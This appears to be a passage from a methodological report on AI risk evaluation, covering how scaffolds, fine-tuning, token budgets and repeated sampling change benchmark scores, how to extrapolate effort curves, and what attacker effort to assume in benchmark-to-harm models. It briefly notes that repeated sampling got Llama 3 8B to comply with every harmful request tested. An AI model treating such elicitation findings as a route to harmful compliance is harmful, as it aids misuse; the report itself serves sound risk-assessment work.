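Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a coarser scale with two levels to account for the large differences between scaffolds when forecasting the scores of future AI agents. "Low elicitation" meant their own simple scaffold, with a command line, Python and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. "High elicitation" meant the best publicly reported result. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% at the low level and 62.2% at the high level.

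For January 2026, they forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench. They suggest that the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put far less effort into elicitation on that benchmark. If so, "high" stands for different amounts of effort on the two benchmarks. The high level also depends on scores, since a team that worked just as hard but scored worse would not set it. The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was probably too optimistic, at least for public submissions, the best of which solved 79.2% by the end of 2025.

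That figure comes from *Coding Agents Have Converged*, an audit of the leaderboard by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), which also shows how much two levels leave out. Nine submissions ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different scaffolds, and they solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Three of them used the same named scaffold at different dates and solved 198, 277 and 314 issues, so recording a scaffold's name without its version is too vague.

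### How much of a score comes from the scaffold?

The leaderboard is weak evidence on this question because different teams chose different pairings of model and scaffold. A crossed experiment avoids this problem by running every model in every scaffold. The largest recent one is *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models and five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Eleven of the models ran in all five scaffolds.

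The table splits the variation in average scores into parts. The scaffold's share is large if some scaffolds are better for models in general. The pairing's share is large if particular scaffolds suit particular models.

| Experiment | Model | Scaffold | Pairing | Rerunning the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, 11 models | 95.7% | 0.36% | 4.0% | Included in pairing |
| Koc and colleagues, five best models | 65.6% | 16.5% | About 18% | Included in pairing |
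| Wang and colleagues, 5 models and 5 scaffolds | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

These shares depend heavily on which models are included. The full set in the first row includes some very weak models, and its average pass rates range from 18.8% to 62.5%, which makes the other shares look small. Differences in points are easier to interpret. A typical model's pass rate varied by 6.2 points across the five scaffolds, and Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi. The scaffolds' averages differed by only 2.4 points.

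This is a serious problem for a common scale. A single number per scaffold that shifts every model's score equally can only account for the variation in the "Scaffold" column. That column contains about half of the variation connected with scaffolds in the last two rows and less than a tenth in the first row, although some of the remainder in the first row is noise. Choosing a better scale wouldn't help, because these figures are already based on the best possible one.

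The effect of pairing a model with a particular scaffold can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four scaffolds on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 7.9 points more than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 30.2 points less in PI, a lean scaffold. Judging from the transcripts, one reason for such differences may be that PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands, and a model that does this loses little when the scaffold sets none.

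On software repair, the simplest scaffold may now be enough. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared Claude Code, a full product with many tools and automatic summaries, with mini-SWE-agent, which has a single command-line tool and no memory management. Their average scores across four models on the main part of SWE-bench Verified differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one (13% in the median case). But a third scaffold, OpenCode, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another.

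Pimpale and colleagues' two levels were 29 points apart on the same benchmark with a 2024 model. Newer models seem to depend less on the scaffold on this benchmark, though Liu and Han tested general products rather than scaffolds tuned for the leaderboard.

A benchmark-to-harm model needs differences between AI models that persist when the scaffold changes. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a formula for how reliably a benchmark could rank models if it had unlimited tasks:

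highest possible reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_pairing / n)

V_model is the variance between models, V_pairing is the variance from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.75 with three, regardless of the number of tasks. On the nine benchmarks for which Hardy and colleagues report separate figures, the reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models and at least 0.935 for ranking pairs of model and scaffold. Most of these benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates for models are quite uncertain.

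Harm modellers would probably do better to run every model in the same two or three scaffolds and average the scores than to give each scaffold a grade. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that no fixed correction for the scaffold could recover a ranking of models from the SWE-bench submissions, because the scaffolds ranked differently depending on the model. Where old evaluations can't be rerun, the scaffold's name, version and settings are still worth recording.

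### Compute-equivalent gain

A different approach is to grade an enhancement by how much it improves the score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit that could cover prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning alike. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a score as much as the enhancement does. The calculation has four steps:

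1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, at which a model without the enhancement would reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 40 on its own and 54 with a new scaffold. Without the scaffold, other models in the same family gain 20 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The scaffold's 14-point gain therefore equals the gain from about 5 times as much training compute (10^(14/20) ≈ 5), so its compute-equivalent gain is about 5.

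Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results and ran no new experiments. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Many of these figures are lower bounds. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters, helped by a second model that picked the best of 100 answers, did better on mathematical word problems than a model with 175 billion. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

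The same enhancement can produce very different gains on different tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, showed a gain of more than 20 on mathematics and factual questions but no significant gain on translation. OpenAI's InstructGPT training produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, as judged by human raters, but little or none on many standard language benchmarks.

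The largest estimate was 1.2 million, for a model that had been fine-tuned on scientific papers and took a majority vote among its answers to difficult mathematics problems. Davidson and colleagues consider some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high. Such estimates can arise when extra training compute does little to raise the benchmark score. In the invented example, if a tenfold rise in training compute added only 2 points instead of 20, the scaffold's 14 points would be equivalent to a 10-million-fold increase in training compute.

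Scaffolds are especially hard to measure in this unit. Davidson and colleagues lacked the data to give a figure for two of the scaffolding methods they surveyed, and they note that the unit makes no sense for tasks that a bare language model can't do at all. Developers also no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, which makes measurement harder for outsiders.

### Why the gain can be circular

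Tokens, hours and dollars are inputs to elicitation, but the compute-equivalent gain is an outcome, so using it as an effort covariate can be circular. In the invented example, the analyst would convert the enhanced score of 54 to a common basis by subtracting 20·log10(5), which is 14, and get 40, the score the evaluators had already measured in the first step. Estimating the gain took much more work than that first test but added no information about ability.

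Borrowing the gain from another model would avoid the circularity. But like borrowing γ, it assumes that both models respond alike, which the crossed experiments make hard to believe.

A small gain is also ambiguous, because the evaluators may have elicited badly or the model may have had little capability left to elicit. A harm model has to distinguish these cases, because an attacker could expect to do much better than the evaluators only in the first.

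### Forecasting future gains

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to extend Davidson and colleagues' figures into a forecast of how fast compute-equivalent gains grow over time, as part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, other people can keep enhancing it, so a risk estimate made on release day may soon be too low. Lifland and colleagues arrived at very rough rates, said that much of the reasoning was guesswork, and concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that forecasters needed new experiments.

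A major unknown was how well enhancements combine. Two enhancements with gains of 5 each would have a combined gain of 25 if their effects multiplied, but only 5 if both fixed the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues' figures contain examples close to both extremes. Adding a majority vote to the model fine-tuned on scientific papers multiplied its estimated gain by about 700 on the difficult mathematics problems, but only raised it from 5 to 6 on an easier set. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques to their system one after another. Three slightly lowered the share of coding problems solved, though the full set raised it from 6.7% to 12.2%.

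Lifland, Becker and Campos recommend measuring enhancements directly on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, instead of relying on gains for an average task. This seems right for a benchmark-to-harm model, given how much Toolformer's gain varied between kinds of tasks.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is easier to measure than a scaffold, because evaluators can count the examples or tokens that the model trains on and express the compute as a share of the compute used in the original training. If the model's size is unchanged, that share is roughly the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of original training tokens. The model that picked the best of 100 answers trained on 7,500 problems, each with 100 solutions of about 200 tokens. That makes about 150 million tokens, or about 0.05% of the 300 billion in the original training. Davidson and colleagues found that the share was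 typically below 1%, though it was about 10% for the model fine-tuned on scientific papers.

An effort record is more useful if it gives the absolute amount of compute spent on an enhancement rather than its share of training compute, because the same amount is a different share for models of different sizes. Fine-tuning Orca, a small model that learned from the answers of larger ones, took about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2.5% of its original training compute. The same number of operations would be only about 0.01% of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

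WebGPT, which learned to answer questions with a web browser, improved more from having eight times as many human demonstrations than from growing from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. But neither the amount of data nor the compute reflects the quality of the examples. In one mathematics project, people marked 800,000 individual steps of reasoning as right or wrong. The fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the original training compute and had a compute-equivalent gain of about 8. Even at five seconds a step, the marking would have taken around 1,100 hours, so a record of the compute alone would leave out nearly all of the effort.

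The record should also name the scaffold that produced the training examples. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another.

Finally, evaluators need a rule for the developer's own post-training, which METR's experiment suggests can matter more than any scaffold. Most evaluators receive a model after post-training and can't repeat or undo it, so it makes sense to count post-training as part of the model's ability and record only the fine-tuning they add. Evaluators who start from a published base model have to do the post-training themselves and should record it separately.

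## Can effort curves be extrapolated to a fully elicited ceiling?

An effort curve plots a model's score on a fixed set of tasks against elicitation effort. If the curve levels off, the score it approaches is the fully elicited ceiling. A benchmark-to-harm model could use that ceiling as its input instead of a measured score, and would then need neither a benchmark effort term nor a reference effort. But evaluators can observe only the part of the curve they can afford to measure, so they have to estimate the ceiling by fitting a formula to that part and extrapolating to higher budgets that nobody has tested.

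### Four candidate shapes

In these formulas, S is the score in percent and E is the effort, measured, for example, in tokens per attempt. The other letters are constants that the analyst estimates.

| Shape | Formula | What happens as effort grows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log effort | S = a + γ·log10(E) | Each tenfold rise adds γ points, without limit |
| Power law | S = a·E^b | Each tenfold rise multiplies the score by 10^b, without limit |
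| Exponential approach | S = C·(1 − e^(−E/τ)) | The score gets close to the ceiling C soon after E passes τ |
| Logistic in log effort | S = C / (1 + (M/E)^b) | The score passes C/2 at E = M, then approaches C slowly |

Linear regression of the score on log effort fits the straight line. The power law needs the same regression on the logarithm of the score, which is undefined when the score is zero. For the two shapes with a ceiling, software searches for the constants that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the data. If the ceiling C is known, linear regression can also fit the logistic curve, because ln(S / (C − S)), where S is the score, is linear in log effort.

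The first two shapes can approximate the curve well over a limited range, but they eventually fail because no score can exceed 100%. The exponential approach usually rises too abruptly, going from 10% to 95% of its ceiling as effort grows 28-fold, while many real effort curves rise over a much wider range. Adding an exponent b gives the Weibull curve, S = C·(1 − e^(−(E/τ)^b)), which can rise over a wider range.

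The points on an effort curve are correlated, because an attempt that succeeds at 1 million tokens also counts as a success at 10 million. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent, so it overstates how much evidence there is. Resampling whole tasks, with all their attempts, and refitting the curve each time gives more accurate error margins.

It also matters whether the evaluators or the agents decided how much compute each run used. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher even when the agent and model were the same (a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs). But an agent may continue because its search is already going well, so a curve fitted to the compute that agents chose to use does not necessarily show what a larger budget would achieve.

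### Three scores and four different limits

In an invented example, a model scores 15, 30 and 45 with budgets of 0.1 million, 1 million and 10 million tokens. The straight line S = 30 + 15·log10(E / 1 million) passes through all three points. So does a logistic curve with a ceiling of C = 60, M = 1 million and b = 0.477. The values of ln(S / (C − S)) are −1.10, 0 and 1.10, which are equally spaced, as the logistic formula requires.

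Two other S-shaped curves, the Weibull and the Gompertz, also fit exactly. The Gompertz curve, S = C·e^(−(M/E)^b), approaches its ceiling more gradually than the logistic.

| Curve through 15, 30 and 45 | Ceiling | Prediction at 100M tokens | Prediction at 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log effort | None | 60 | 75 |
| Gompertz | 79.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |
| Logistic | 60 | 54 | 57.9 |
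| Weibull | 49.4 | 49.3 | 49.4 |

Each tenfold rise in tokens added 15 points, with no visible decline in the gains, so the data can't identify the ceiling. Any estimate of when the gains will start to shrink comes from the choice of formula rather than from the scores.

One more run at 100 million tokens might not distinguish between the four curves. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with one attempt each, a score near 55 can have a standard error of about 5 points, so a result of 55 would be compatible with all four. Repeating each task several times would help, but each attempt would cost ten times as much as in the previous run.

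### Tasks still unsolved when the budget runs out

If an agent hasn't solved a task after 10 million tokens, the evaluators know only that it needs more than 10 million, if it can solve the task at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical trials that end while some patients are still alive have the same problem, and the same methods apply.

Censoring matters most when attempts stop at different points. In another invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at a task. Two succeed within 1 million tokens, a time limit then stops four others at 2 million, and two of the remaining four succeed before 10 million. Counting the stopped attempts as failures gives a success rate of 40%, and leaving them out gives 67%. The Kaplan–Meier method uses the attempts still running at each stage to estimate the chance of remaining unsolved through that stage, then multiplies these chances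 together. The chance of remaining unsolved throughout is 8/10 × 2/4 = 0.4, so the estimated success rate is 60%.

A hazard model goes further by estimating the chance of success at each step, given no success so far, and relating it to other variables. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses both methods to study when agents end an episode early by making a claim, treating agents that never do so as censored at step 20. Its hazard model is a logistic regression:

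ln(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β·X

Here h is the chance that the event happens at step t, α_t is a separate constant for each step, and X is the set of experimental conditions. For an effort curve, the event would be solving the task, t would be a band of token use, and X could include the scaffold.

Both methods assume that the stopped attempts would have done about as well as the ones that continued. This is reasonable when attempts stop at a time limit unrelated to progress, but doubtful when they stop because the agent is stuck. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 94% of FrontierMath attempts without feedback ended because the model was repeating the same answer, and 6% used up their tokens. Treating the attempts that ended in repetition as ordinary censored attempts would probably overestimate the ceiling.

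An analyst can estimate a ceiling from censored data by modeling C, the share of tasks that the agent could ever solve, and F(E), the probability that it has solved such a task by effort E. A task solved at effort E contributes C·f(E) to the likelihood, where f is the density of F. A task still unsolved at the cap contributes 1 − C·F(cap), because the agent may never be able to solve it or may need more effort than the cap allows.

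This uses the data correctly but doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the first invented example, 55 of every 100 tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens. According to the logistic curve, the agent would eventually solve 15 of them and never solve the other 40. The Gompertz curve implies that it would solve about 35 and never solve about 20, and the straight line implies that it would solve all 55 by about 46 billion tokens.

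### Success over repeated attempts

Trying again from scratch is the simplest way to spend more effort, and its mathematics is the best understood. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. The chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially.

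The average over a benchmark behaves differently, because tasks have different values of p. Suppose these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. This share falls approximately as a power law, even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially. The easy tasks are solved early, so the average comes to depend on the tasks with a tiny p.

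*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The paper models the share of problems solved within k attempts as c ≈ exp(a·k^b), which rises towards 100% when a and b are both negative. The formula fitted most of the paper's curves but was visibly off for some, especially on formal mathematical proofs. With tokens in place of attempts, it also comes within 0.6 points of all three scores in the invented example, so a ceiling of 100 fits those scores too.

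*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law by proving that, under mild conditions, one with exponent −b appears if and only if the density of tasks with per-attempt success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. This means there must be enough very hard tasks, in the right proportions. Llama 3 8B was the one exception in the paper's data. Attempts to get it to comply with harmful requests succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

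This suggests that it is better to estimate the distribution of p first and calculate the forecast curve from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method gave about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, then tested forecasts on real data. They predicted success rates for up to 1,000 attempts from much smaller samples and checked them against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. The straight-line method did particularly badly, often predicting success rates above 100%. The method from the earlier paper consistently underestimated success at large k. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the counts of successes and failures,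 and allocated more of their attempts to the hardest problems. For some models, this reduced the mean squared error by a factor of more than ten, making the typical error less than a third as large.

They give exact errors for one synthetic test, in which they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 256 total attempts across 64 problems. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

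| Method | Equal attempts per problem | More attempts on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (beta distribution fitted in bins) | 17 | 5 |
| Beta distribution fitted to the counts | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This test favours the new method. The true values of p were spread evenly, which is a special case of the beta distribution, so the method already had the right formula.

Forecasting is harder when some tasks in a benchmark are impossible. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which the model had a 30% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. The true curve levels off at 50%, but with too few attempts at the impossible half, the forecast was too high. After 20 failures, an impossible problem looks the same as one with a 0.1% chance of success. A beta distribution gives no problem a probability of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows.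 Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that allows for a group of impossible problems, which at least makes it possible to fit a lower ceiling.

The theory requires independent attempts with a fixed p. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that reads its error messages and tries something else, or a person who rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

### How far ahead have forecasts worked?

For agents that learn during a long run, the best evidence comes from averages over many tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and measured effort in hours. Curves for single tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the averages were smooth. A logistic curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours, with its ceiling estimated from the data, predicted each model's average scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below 1 point.

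A good fit to the same data reveals little about the ceiling. Over the full runs, the typical error was 0.390 points for the logistic curve, 0.402 for Gompertz and 0.404 for Weibull. A straight line in log time had a larger error of 0.717, though it has one constant fewer. The data therefore support a curve that bends, but they barely distinguish between the three shapes, whose ceilings ranged from 49 to 80 in the invented example.

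*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 71 tasks from EdgeBench and a second benchmark, AutoLab. It fitted curves to the first 8 of 12 hours on EdgeBench and the first 60% of the budget on AutoLab, then predicted the rest. Its method links each AI model's curve to that model's scores on 29 other benchmarks, and had a typical error of 2.31 points. Fitting a separate logistic curve to each AI model gave an error of 2.52. Assuming that scores would stop rising gave an error of 3.10, so the paper's method reduced that error by about a quarter.

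Zheng and colleagues fixed the ceiling at 100, whereas EdgeBench estimated it from the data. Both approaches forecast well because effort grew by a factor of less than two between the end of the fitted data and the last prediction, and the ceiling hardly affects forecasts over so short a range. Neither study tested an extrapolation close to the 100-fold increase from 10 million to 1 billion tokens.

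The later part of a curve also depends on fewer successes. Between the first and last intervals that Zheng and colleagues examined, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models that improved on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%. A few late breakthroughs can therefore change the estimated ceiling considerably.

AISI describes estimating high-budget performance from cheaper runs as an open question, and wrote in mid-2026 that it was developing methods to do this. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it finds by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its budget grows. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a later tool that stops an evaluation once its results are precise or stable. The tool saves money at the budgets evaluators choose, but it doesn't predict scores at larger budgets.

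### Predicting tokens from human task time

Human task time offers another way to judge what a larger budget might do. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking puzzles, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed followed roughly a power law:

tokens needed = a · (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If an agent needed 2 million tokens for a one-hour task, it would need about 16 to 40 million for a 20-hour one under this formula. AISI's simulated corporate network takes an expert roughly 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

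Knowing how long a task takes humans helps in interpreting censored tasks. If an agent fails a 20-hour task with 2.5 million tokens, evaluators learn very little, because the budget was probably too small for any agent. If it fails a ten-minute task with 50 million tokens, the task is more likely to be beyond the agent's ability. An analyst could account for this in a model of censored data by letting the expected number of tokens depend on human completion time.

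The relation doesn't predict whether a particular model can solve a task, however large its budget. It also includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it omits those that would have needed more than the largest budget. Those tasks are probably long, so the true exponent may be higher. AISI warns that individual tasks vary widely around the trend and that it hasn't tested other fields.

AISI's rounded example also doesn't match its exponent. In the example, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a week of work takes billions, an increase of at least 100,000-fold. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so an exponent of 1.0 would give only a 2,400-fold increase. Until the underlying paper appears, it seems safer to use the relation between task length and tokens to compare tasks of similar length than to extend it from minutes to weeks.

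### Does a ceiling exist?

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups public benchmark results by the model's release date and the number of tokens it used, then averages the ten best scores in each group. In every release period, scores level off beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training compute also score higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that, if the trend holds, a given amount of training compute puts an upper limit on what extra inference can achieve.

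Each point in these averages combines different models, however, so the averages are not effort curves. A model may use many tokens because it is struggling, which would make the averaged curve look flatter than any single model's. The number of tokens at the peak has also generally grown over time, so evaluators can't use an old model's plateau to decide how many tokens are enough for a new one.

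One model's curve may flatten because of the test protocol, even if the model has not reached its ceiling. Scores on HealthBench plateau early, but in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, splitting the full budget among ten attempts instead of spending it on one long attempt raised the share of conversations that passed a fixed mark from 50% to 78%. The models could produce better answers than the single attempt had shown, though a user would still need to recognise the best one.

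Agents on open-ended problems show a similar pattern. *When Agents Slow Down* followed four agents on 14 problems for up to 100 million tokens and compared them with fresh, independent attempts. The best of n independent attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), which means a gain of exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold rise in tokens on any problem with continuous scores. In several cases the agents gained faster than that at first, but in the pooled results all four had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. On programming contest problems, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents, so better solutions were still possible.

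A plateau can also be specific to one model and test. Nearly all successes in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* came within 2.5 million tokens, but stronger models kept solving more of AISI's own hacking puzzles at far larger budgets.

A ceiling extrapolated from an effort curve may not hold when new techniques appear. A technique that halves the tokens a model needs leaves the ceiling unchanged, but one that supplies a missing tool can raise scores at every level of effort, including the ceiling. Similarly, better scaffolds nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. A ceiling fitted to results from the simplest scaffold could not have predicted that gain, even with data from runs that used more tokens.

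Defining the ceiling as the best score that any technique could ever produce is nearly uninformative. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem if allowed unlimited attempts. With a perfect checker and no limit on cost, even a weak model therefore has a ceiling of 100%. Without a perfect checker, the limit depends on how well the user can choose among the answers. When attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the scores from two common methods of choosing an answer rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

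A model can fall short of 100% for reasons unrelated to the model itself. In Brown and colleagues' study, one model did so on a set of school mathematics problems because one of the official answers was wrong.

A ceiling can exist for a specified scaffold, checking method and way of dividing the budget, and it is worth estimating if the effort curve has clearly started to flatten. This ceiling is not fully elicited in the sense a harm model requires, because an attacker can change the scaffold.

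### Summaries that need no ceiling

Evaluators can summarise an effort curve without estimating its limit. They can report the score at a stated level of effort, the slope at that level, the effort needed to reach a fixed score, or the score at a practical plateau, where further effort adds less than a chosen amount. The score at a stated level of effort always exists, but the practical plateau is undefined if the curve never flattens that much, and the effort needed for a fixed score is undefined if the model never reaches it.

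The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human expert would make equal progress on the same problem. Agents today tend to be ahead on small budgets and human experts on large ones, so their progress curves cross. If an agent is ahead at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon is undefined.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how the measure works. Each 1% cut in training time costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. In agent runs costing up to $10,000 in tokens and experiments, Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300 and GPT-5.5 about $2,300. Older models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but repeated timings of their programs showed no real gain. Any curve that tracks the best score so far can likewise rise from noise alone.

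The horizon depends heavily on what an improvement costs people. If a 1% improvement cost them $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be only $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. A harm model could use such a horizon only if someone had measured how human progress on the dangerous task grows with spending, and such measurements are rare.

### From an uncertain ceiling to an uncertain harm prediction

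The invented example shows how extrapolation affects a harm model's predictions. The AI model scored 45 at 10 million tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that a harm model fitted at any level of effort has the same equation as before, uplift = −5 + 0.5·score. The table gives the range of predictions from the four curves that fit the three scores exactly. The straight line's limit is set at 100, the maximum possible score.

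| Input to the harm model | Score | Predicted uplift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at 10M tokens | 45 | 17.5 |
| Extrapolated to 100M tokens | 49.3 to 60 | 19.7 to 25.0 |
| Extrapolated to 1 billion tokens | 49.4 to 75 | 19.7 to 32.5 |
| Limit of the curve | 49.4 to 100 | 19.7 to 45.0 |

The measured score has some error too, and a standard error of 5 points in the score becomes 2.5 points in the uplift. But the range at the limit is about 25 points wide, and it comes entirely from the choice of formula, not from chance in the benchmark runs or the human trials. An analyst who fits only the logistic curve would report an uplift of 25 with a narrow interval, because the interval would include uncertainty about the constants but not about the shape. A simulation of the harm forecast should therefore draw a shape at random, then draw the constants for that shape, and then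 calculate the harm.

Uncertain ceilings also attenuate the slope of the harm model if the analyst uses them to fit it. In a large data set whose true ceilings were spread like the abilities of the three invented models above (20, 40 and 60), errors with a standard deviation of 12 points would shrink the slope from 0.5 to about 0.32. Errors of 3 points, which are realistic for a score measured at a fixed budget with repeated attempts, would shrink it only to 0.48.

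The errors are unlikely to be purely random. On benchmarks where older models' scores level off early, the newest models are often still improving when the budget runs out, so their estimated ceilings depend most on the formula. If the formula puts those ceilings too low, the harm model will underestimate the risk from the most capable models, where accurate predictions matter most.

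## At what level of effort should harm be predicted?

A fitted benchmark-to-harm model gives a different prediction for each level of effort by the people who misuse the AI model, so the analyst has to choose a level. In the earlier invented example, a model with an ability of 70 had a predicted uplift of 30 percentage points if its users worked as hard as the participants in the anchor studies. For other users, the prediction is:

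uplift = 30 + δ·log10(users' effort / effort in the anchor studies)

With δ = 5, each tenfold rise in effort adds 5 points.

The choice of effort level for predicting harm is separate from the choice of reference effort for the benchmark. If γ is the same for every model, moving the reference effort from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 15 points to every ability and lowers the constant by 7.5, so the predictions stay the same. When the analyst raises the users' effort, the ability score should stay at the reference effort, because raising the score for an attacker's larger token budget and then adding the δ term would count the same effort twice.

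### Four candidate levels

Suppose each participant in the anchor studies used $100 worth of labour and computing. The dollar figures in the table are invented. The last column shows how much the prediction depends on δ, which hardly any study has measured.

| Level of effort | Question it answers | Effort | Uplift if δ = 5 | Uplift if δ is 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effort in the anchor study | What would people like the participants achieve with the new model? | $100 | 30 | 30 |
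| What a named threat actor could afford | What could this attacker achieve? | $10,000 | 40 | 30 to 50 |
| The most any evaluator has spent | What could someone achieve with the heaviest elicitation tried so far? | $100,000 | 45 | 30 to 60 |
| An estimated ceiling | What could anyone ever achieve? | No limit | Undefined | Undefined |

Predicting harm at the anchor study's level of effort requires no δ and stays closest to the evidence. This level is right for forecasting the next trial of the same kind, but it's probably too low for a determined attacker if the study's participants were novices with an afternoon's training.

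The record for the most effort any evaluator has put in is useful as a stress test, because somebody has worked at that level. However, the record rises whenever evaluators get bigger budgets. If analysts predicted harm from each new model at the record level of effort at the time, their predictions would rise even if the models stayed equally capable.

A ceiling would matter most for a model whose release nobody can reverse. But the logarithmic effort term has no ceiling, and estimates from curves that do level off can differ widely.

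For misuse, predicting harm at the threat actor's level of effort suits the purpose of most harm models, which is to estimate how much harm attackers would cause. It also fits SaferAI's six-step method, which starts by choosing an attacker for each scenario. The analyst could give each attacker a budget and add up the results. Suppose 1,000 amateurs would spend $100 each, ten professionals would spend $10,000 each, and everyone makes one attempt. The AI model then adds about 300 successes among the amateurs and 4 among the professionals, or about 304 in total. Using the professionals' level for everyone would give 404, a third too many. The professionals might still account for most of the damage if each of their successes did far more harm.

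### Putting a budget on an attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes existing work on attackers' characteristics as scattered. One category it cites, "professional opportunistic effort", covers a single person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. STIX 2.1, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence, has twelve types of actor, such as criminal and terrorist, along with terms for role and sophistication. The STIX terms are mainly labels for sorting reports and don't form a scale for setting evaluation effort. The paper proposes six attributes so that developers can describe the attackers they worry about in common terms and design evaluations to match.

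The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines a much stronger attacker in its glossary. This attacker is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who already have major attack infrastructure and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The definition concerns the security of AI companies, so it doesn't set a level for elicitation, but an analyst could borrow it. Ignoring the exchange rate, the budget is 100 times the lone professional's, which would raise the predicted uplift in the example from 40 to 50 points. Both budgets cover a whole operation, though. If either attacker spent only a tenth of the money on elicitation, the predicted uplift would be 5 points lower.

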